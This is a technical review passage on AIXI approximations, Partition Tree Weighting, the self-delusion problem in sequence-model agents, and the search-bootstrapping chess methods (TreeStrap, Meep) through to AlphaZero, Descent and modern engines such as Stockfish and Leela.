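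In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) describe DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent to which people can add models while it is running. The agent gives a new model the weight it would have had if its past predictions had been as good as the agent's own, so a new model that predicts well can gain influence quickly. The agent can also drop old models to save memory. They report that it adapted quickly to new knowledge in experiments that again included epidemic control.

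To choose an action, this agent uses each model to estimate how much reward the action would bring, then takes a weighted average of the estimates. It calculates each estimate as if that model were correct, so, unlike AIXI, it doesn't plan experiments to find out which model is right.

These two agents build directly on MC-AIXI, sharing authors and a learning method with it. Some other recent work is connected much more loosely. For example, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites Veness's paper only to show that practical approximations are an area of interest.

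### An agent that does not plan

The most direct recent comparison is *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), by Kim and Lee, two researchers outside this group. They designed an agent called AIQI that has no environment model and does no tree search. It predicts from its history how much total reward will follow each action, then usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run if the true pattern of rewards is among the hypotheses it considers.

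Kim and Lee used CTW as the predictor in their experiments and took MC-AIXI from a public program called pyaixi. On rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time. But MC-AIXI ran for only 10,000 cycles, against 100,000 for AIQI, and with fewer simulations than in the original tests, where it needed five million cycles for Kuhn poker. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result therefore shows that planning takes a lot of computation on small problems, but it doesn't show that AIQI would earn more reward in the end.

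### From agents to compression

Veness then worked on better predictors. Several of his papers from 2012 to 2014 extend CTW, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues list them among the work that enlarged the model class for AIXI approximations. One deals with sources that change over time. The KT estimators in MC-AIXI count every past bit equally, so if the box with two buttons changed its rules halfway through, the old counts would keep distorting the predictions.

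Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, solve this by averaging over ways to cut the past into segments, with a fresh predictor for each segment. The formula is almost the same as the one for context trees. For $n$ bits and a tree of depth $d$,

$$\mathrm{PTW}_d(x_{1:n}) = \tfrac12\,\rho(x_{1:n}) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{1:k})\,\mathrm{PTW}_{d-1}(x_{k+1:n}), \qquad k = 2^{d-1}$$

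Here $\rho$ is the basic predictor, such as a KT estimator. The first term covers the case where nothing changed, and the second covers a change at the midpoint, with possible further changes within each half.

For the sequence 0011, a single KT estimator gives a probability of 3/128, while the formula gives 5/16 for each half. Weighted equally, the two terms are 6/512 and 25/512, so the weight on a change in the middle rises from 0.5 to about 0.81 after four bits. The method stores only about 20 partial results for a sequence of a million bits.

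The paper is about data compression and doesn't involve an agent. It is linked to MC-AIXI by a shared author and by the prior, which both take from CTW. Veness later used its method to build an agent.

### Self-delusion

A simple way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it predict the next action in a sequence and then carry out that action. This is risky because the predictor may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, including Veness and Hutter, call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

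The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is. It picks one at random and treats its own choice as proof that the prize is there, so it assigns winning a probability of 1 when the true probability is 1/2.

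The mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model trained on this expert picks arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as the expert's, the choice raises the odds that arm 3 is best by a factor of six, and the loss lowers them by a factor of three. The probability rises from 0.20 to 0.33 despite the loss. If the model ignores its own choice and learns only from the result, the probability falls to about 0.08.

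Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The deluded version settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, while the corrected version was mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three. These runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

The correction is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which means removing their probabilities from Bayes' rule:

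$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a) \quad\longrightarrow\quad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. MC-AIXI already followed this rule, because it never updated its estimators on its own action bits. The problem becomes pressing when the policy comes from a model of the whole sequence, since the same model then has to learn from other agents' actions but not from its own.

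Language models are the obvious case. They learn from text written by people who often knew things they did not write down, and then continue from text they have produced themselves. In the paper's example, a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own statement as proof that they are.

The two forms of Bayes' rule give nearly the same answer if the observations reveal the hidden facts clearly. If they do not, one remedy is to train the model on its own choices while an expert says what the right action would have been. This is impossible with only recordings of the expert, and the authors left that case as an open problem.

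### An agent built from a compressor

Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, use this correction to turn a compression method into an agent. They look for the shortest code that describes everything that passes between an agent and its environment. Such a code assigns a probability to each possible action, so the agent can act by sampling from it:

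$$\hat\pi(a\mid h) = \sum_\rho w_\rho\,\pi_\rho(a\mid h)$$

Each $\pi_\rho$ is the desired policy for one possible environment $\rho$, and $h$ is the history. The agent avoids self-delusion because the weights $w_\rho$ depend only on how well each environment predicted the percepts, not on the agent's actions. If each $\pi_\rho$ is the best policy for its environment, this amounts to Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that picks a plausible environment at random and acts as if it were the true one.

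The authors apply the idea to slot machines whose arms change their odds without warning. Their algorithm, ActivePTW, uses Partition Tree Weighting to sample how long the current odds have been in place. It then samples the odds from the data since then and plays the arm whose sampled odds are best. In tests with randomly timed changes, ActivePTW generally beat the competing algorithms, but UCB, a simple method that favours arms with few trials, did best when there were many arms and frequent changes. When the odds never changed, ActivePTW did about as well as ordinary Thompson sampling.

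It can still fail to detect a change. In one test with ten arms, the arm that was best at first gave a reward 20% of the time throughout, but halfway through, another arm's rate rose from 10% to 80%. Playing the first arm gave no sign of this, so the basic version mostly kept playing that arm. A version that was forced to explore at random did better. MC-AIXI had needed random actions for a similar reason.

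## Learning chess from self-play, and the research that followed

The chess program in the second part of the thesis learns from minimax search. The search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions at that depth with the evaluation function, and passes the scores back up the tree. Each earlier position gets the highest score among the next positions if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The line in which both sides play their best moves is called the principal variation.

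Alpha-beta search finds the same best move with less work. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it one pawn ahead. It then tries a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that leaves the program two pawns behind. The second move is worth at most −2, so the program can skip the opponent's other replies. This lets it search deeper in the same time, but gives it only an upper bound on the second move's value.

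Veness and colleagues train the evaluation function to predict the result of a search, a method they call search bootstrapping. If the function could match a search of depth $D$ exactly, a search of depth $k$ with the new function would be equivalent to a search of depth $k+D$ with the old one.

### Earlier ways of learning from search

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already learned from search. After each side had moved, it searched again and adjusted the score of the earlier position towards the new result. In 1998, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver's *KnightCap* introduced TD-Leaf, a variant that instead adjusts the score of the position at the end of the principal variation.

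Baxter and colleagues' chess program, KnightCap, started with standard values for the pieces (1 for a pawn, 12 for a queen) and nearly every other evaluation weight at zero. It played people and other programs on an internet chess server, and in 308 games its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, which they equate with a human master.

This success depended on good starting weights and suitable opponents. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games. Players on the server preferred opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap's opponents got better as it did. A version that started with the standard piece values but trained on 600 games against itself scored only 11% against the version that had trained online.

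Veness and his co-authors blame the methods themselves. Samuel's method and TD-Leaf adjust the score of only one position after each search, although the search tree may contain millions. They also learn only from positions in the game or on the line of best play, while a search has to score many strange positions that follow bad moves. The score they learn toward comes from a search made after further moves in the real game, so if the opponent blunders, the earlier position gets credit for the blunder. For this reason, KnightCap had to ignore most improvements in its score that followed a move it had not predicted.

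### RootStrap and TreeStrap

RootStrap searches from the current position $s$ and moves the score of $s$ towards the result of that same search. The evaluation function is a weighted sum, $H_\theta(s)=\phi(s)\cdot\theta$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the position's features and $\theta$ their weights. If the search gives the value $V(s)$, the update is

$$\delta = V(s)-H_\theta(s), \qquad \Delta\theta = \eta\,\delta\,\phi(s)$$

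where $\eta$ is a small step size. This is gradient descent on the squared error, with $V(s)$ held fixed so that the evaluation moves towards the search and not the other way round.

TreeStrap does the same for every position inside the search tree, using the value that the search found for each one, and adds up the changes:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\sum_{s\in T}\bigl(V(s)-H_\theta(s)\bigr)\,\phi(s)$$

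Here is one such change with invented numbers. An evaluation function has two features, the program's lead in knights and its lead in pawns, with weights of 2 and 1. When the program is a knight up and two pawns down, $\phi=(1,-2)$ and the score is 0. The search returns a value of 1, so $\delta=1$. With $\eta=0.1$, the weights change by $(0.1,-0.2)$ to 2.1 and 0.8, which raises the score to 0.5, halfway to the search value.

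With alpha-beta search, most positions have only a bound. If $b(s)$ is the lower bound and $a(s)$ the upper bound, TreeStrap uses a one-sided error:

$$\delta(s)=\begin{cases} a(s)-H_\theta(s) & \text{if } H_\theta(s)>a(s)\\ b(s)-H_\theta(s) & \text{if } H_\theta(s)<b(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the search in the example had given only a lower bound of 0.6 on the position's value, the score of 0 would be too low and the update would use $\delta=0.6$. With a lower bound of −0.5, the score of 0 would be consistent with the bound and the weights would not change.

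An evaluation function that gave every position the same score would agree with its own search almost everywhere, so the program also needs outside information to learn from. This comes from finished games, which it scores as 9,999 for a win, 0 for a draw and −9,999 for a loss. Once a search finds a forced checkmate, the positions leading up to it get extreme targets, and later searches can carry the information back to still earlier positions.

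### Meep

To test the methods, Veness and colleagues replaced the hand-written evaluation function in Veness's engine Bodo and called the result Meep. The new function had 1,812 features, of which about 100 were active in a typical position. All the weights started as small random numbers. Meep then played itself in games of about five minutes each, and learning used some of its thinking time.

The authors entered many versions of Meep in a tournament of about 16,000 games. The table gives the best rating that each method reached.

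| Method | Positions adjusted after each search | Target | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | None | 250 ± 63 |
| TD-Leaf | End of the principal variation | Next search | 1068 ± 36 |
| RootStrap with alpha-beta | Current position | Same search | 1362 ± 59 |
| TreeStrap with minimax | All positions inside the tree | Same search | 1807 ± 32 |
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | All positions inside the tree | Same search, often only a bound | 2157 ± 31 |

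The comparison between RootStrap and TreeStrap with alpha-beta is the most informative, because both use the same search and differ mainly in how many positions the program learns from. The gap of 795 points corresponds to an expected score of about 99%. TreeStrap with alpha-beta is also rated 350 points higher than the other version of TreeStrap, which uses a different search, so the extra depth from alpha-beta more than makes up for the missing exact values.

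The evidence for taking the target from the same search is weaker. RootStrap beats TD-Leaf by 294 points, but the two methods also differ in which position they adjust. Samuel's method would have been a better comparison because it differs from RootStrap only in the target, but the tournament results don't include it.

These ratings are relative to the untrained player, whose rating was arbitrarily set at 250, so Meep's 2157 does not mean that it played like a human with that rating. Each method's learning curve comes from a single training run, and the margins of error cover luck in the tournament games, not variation between training runs. The gaps are large enough that the order of the methods is probably right, but their exact sizes are less certain.

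The tournament also tested TD-Leaf under conditions where it was already known to struggle. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that a later program, Giraffe, used TD-Leaf and self-play to train a neural network and reached roughly the level of an international master. So TD-Leaf's poor result in Meep does not show that it can never learn well from self-play.

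### Was it master level?

To compare Meep with people, Veness and his co-authors had it play blitz on the Internet Chess Club, with three minutes per side plus three seconds per move. They tested two sets of weights from TreeStrap with alpha-beta, each for about 1,000 games. The rating ranged from 1950 to 2197 with weights learned from self-play, and from 2154 to 2338 with weights learned by playing Shredder, a strong commercial program. TreeStrap therefore also benefits from a good opponent, but much less than KnightCap did.

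The paper's results section describes the self-play rating as "weak master level", while the abstract and conclusion drop the word "weak". Even "weak master" may overstate Meep's strength. KnightCap had reached 2400–2500 on the same site, the Internet Chess Club, a decade earlier, helped by an opening book learned from its games. Baxter and colleagues also estimated that ratings there ran 200 to 250 points higher than on the server where they had treated 2150 as master level. If that was still true in 2009, master level on the Internet Chess Club was at least 2350, which is above the top of both of Meep's ranges.

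Meep also scored 13.5 out of 15 in blitz games against International Masters. A 90% score normally requires a rating about 380 points above the opponents', so this result looks much better than Meep's rating would suggest. However, fifteen games are a small sample, and it is unclear from the paper which set of weights Meep used.

Meep started with some human knowledge of chess. People had chosen its features, which covered material, the squares the pieces stand on, pawn structure, mobility and king safety, and Meep had to learn how much things like a passed pawn or an exposed king matter. It also had a small opening book and a search that looked further ahead when there were captures or checks. Still, the real advance, whether or not Meep deserved the title of master, is that it worked out its own piece values, while KnightCap had never got far without being given sensible ones.

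### Duchess and AlphaZero

Alan Blair, one of Veness's co-authors, later used TreeStrap for Duchess, a chess variant for teams on a board with 117 squares. In *Learning a Multi-Player Chess Game with TreeStrap*, Real and Blair found that the program learned better when they trained the values of the pieces first and then added features for attacking and defending. The version with the added features beat the version with piece values alone by 85 games to 13, with 2 draws. Training both kinds of feature together from the start gave poor results because early games ended while many pieces were still on their starting squares. If a side won with its knight and wizard unmoved, the program credited the win to the wizard's protection of the knight.

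Real and Blair also had to stop the updates from getting too large. One good final move, such as turning a pawn into a queen, can appear at thousands of places in the tree, and each appearance adds an update to the same few weights. They therefore cut the step size to a third with each move further from the current position. They set the starting piece values by hand to save time, so Duchess is not a second test of learning from random weights.

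The best-known successor to this kind of self-play is AlphaZero. David Silver, another of Veness's co-authors, was one of its lead designers. Silver and colleagues list Meep among the earlier programs. They credit its self-play version with beating international masters in 13 of 15 games, a more definite claim than the original paper makes.

AlphaZero uses a neural network that outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Its Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) averages the scores of the positions below a move, whereas minimax uses the score of a single position. After each game, the program trains the network only on the positions that occurred in the game, not on the others in the search tree. It adjusts the move probabilities to match how often the search tried each move, and the predictions to match the final result. AlphaZero therefore learns its moves from search,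 as Meep learned its scores, but learns its scores from the results of games.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, while Meep needed only about a thousand to learn effective weights. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging position evaluations during search suits neural networks because the networks' errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the top of the tree.

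### Minimax learning with neural networks

Veness and his co-authors had hoped to see whether their results carried over to other games. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2020) is the best test so far, though it used neural networks in place of weighted sums. It covered nine board games, including Othello, Hex and Amazons. Each program trained for 48 hours, and Cohen-Solal repeated the whole experiment 32 times. The table shows the average percentage of wins against all the trained programs.

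| Search used in training | All positions in the tree, towards search values | Played positions, towards search values | Played positions, towards final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta | 70.7 | 38.5 | 29.7 |
| MCTS | 53.1 | 61.6 | 30.8 |

Learning from the whole tree worked best by a wide margin with alpha-beta, as it had in Meep, but with MCTS it was better on average to learn only from the positions played. This may be because MCTS visits many positions only a few times, which makes their values unreliable.

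The last column uses AlphaZero's target for its scores, the final result of the game, and it came last with both kinds of search. This doesn't show that the target was a bad choice for AlphaZero, because 48 hours at two seconds per move allow only 86,400 moves, and the final result provides one piece of information per game. The target from the search is more useful when games are scarce. The test matches also used alpha-beta one move deep, which may have favoured the programs that trained with it.

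Cohen-Solal then designed Descent, a search algorithm for training that follows the most promising line to the end of the game, so the tree always contains actual game results. With this and other changes, the program learned Hex from the rules alone and surpassed Mohex 3HNN, the 2018 Computer Olympiad champion. Research on Descent continues, and *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026) cites a report of five gold medals at the Computer Olympiad.

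### Learning from search in today's engines

Veness returned to chess in 2024 to test how well a network could play without any search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024), he and his colleagues used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the 15.3 billion scores. The largest version had 270 million parameters. The network plays by scoring each legal move and choosing the best.

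This is search bootstrapping with a much stronger teacher, but in a single round, since Stockfish stayed the same while Meep's teacher improved along with Meep. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. That gap of almost 600 points is a good reason to be cautious about Meep's online rating. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the network was about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had taught it, and they conclude that perfect imitation of the search is still out of reach.

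Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, is the playing engine that learns most directly from its own search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes Leela as training on the same two targets as AlphaZero, the search's visit counts and the game's final result. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a new network design on a fixed set of Leela's self-play games. The new network reached almost the same strength whether older or newer types of network had played those games, which suggests that the strength of the network that played the games matters far more than its design.

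According to its announcement, Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish remains the strongest engine in tournaments, and it combines a small, fast neural network with alpha-beta search. Silver and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that neural networks with alpha-beta had been unable to compete with faster handcrafted evaluation, but this is no longer true.

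Stockfish also has a feature that closely resembles TreeStrap's update, though the idea came from another engine, Caissa. NextChessMove's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* reproduces the developers' description of the original version. For each arrangement of pawns, the engine records how much search results have differed from the evaluation function's scores, giving more weight to deeper searches. It then slightly corrects the scores of other positions with the same pawns. The correction is based on the same error that TreeStrap uses, $V(s)-H(s)$, but the engine applies it during play without changing the network's weights.

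### Attempts to join the two parts

The two parts of the thesis are independent, but the papers they are based on include proposals for combining their methods. In the chess paper, Veness and colleagues propose using TreeStrap to learn the scores UCT gives to new positions in its tree. For problems that involve chance, they propose training an evaluation function towards the result of an expectimax search.

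Other researchers have since tried something close to both proposals. *Learning Position Evaluation Functions Used in Monte Carlo Softmax Search* (2019) adapts the update rule to another search based on sampling. Cohen-Solal's MCTS programs used UCT with a neural network to score new positions, so the lower row of the table above tests the first proposal fairly directly. Learning from the whole tree worked but was usually not the best choice. For games of chance, *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) combines learning from the whole tree with a version of Descent that averages over chance events.

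MC-AIXI's designers suggested using search bootstrapping to improve ρUCT's rollouts, the random actions that complete each simulated future. They had already tried a simpler method, in which a predictor based on CTW learned which actions ρUCT tended to choose and the rollouts followed its predictions. This improved the agent's results in the cheese maze, and they saw similar behaviour in the other problems they tried. AlphaZero uses much the same principle, since its move probabilities are trained to imitate a search and then guide it.

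Nobody seems to have published a version of MC-AIXI that learns from its search tree as TreeStrap does. Learning this way would be harder than in chess, where the rules are exact and never change. MC-AIXI searches with a model that it is still learning, so many of the values in its early search trees would be wrong, and an evaluation function trained on them would need correcting as the model improved.
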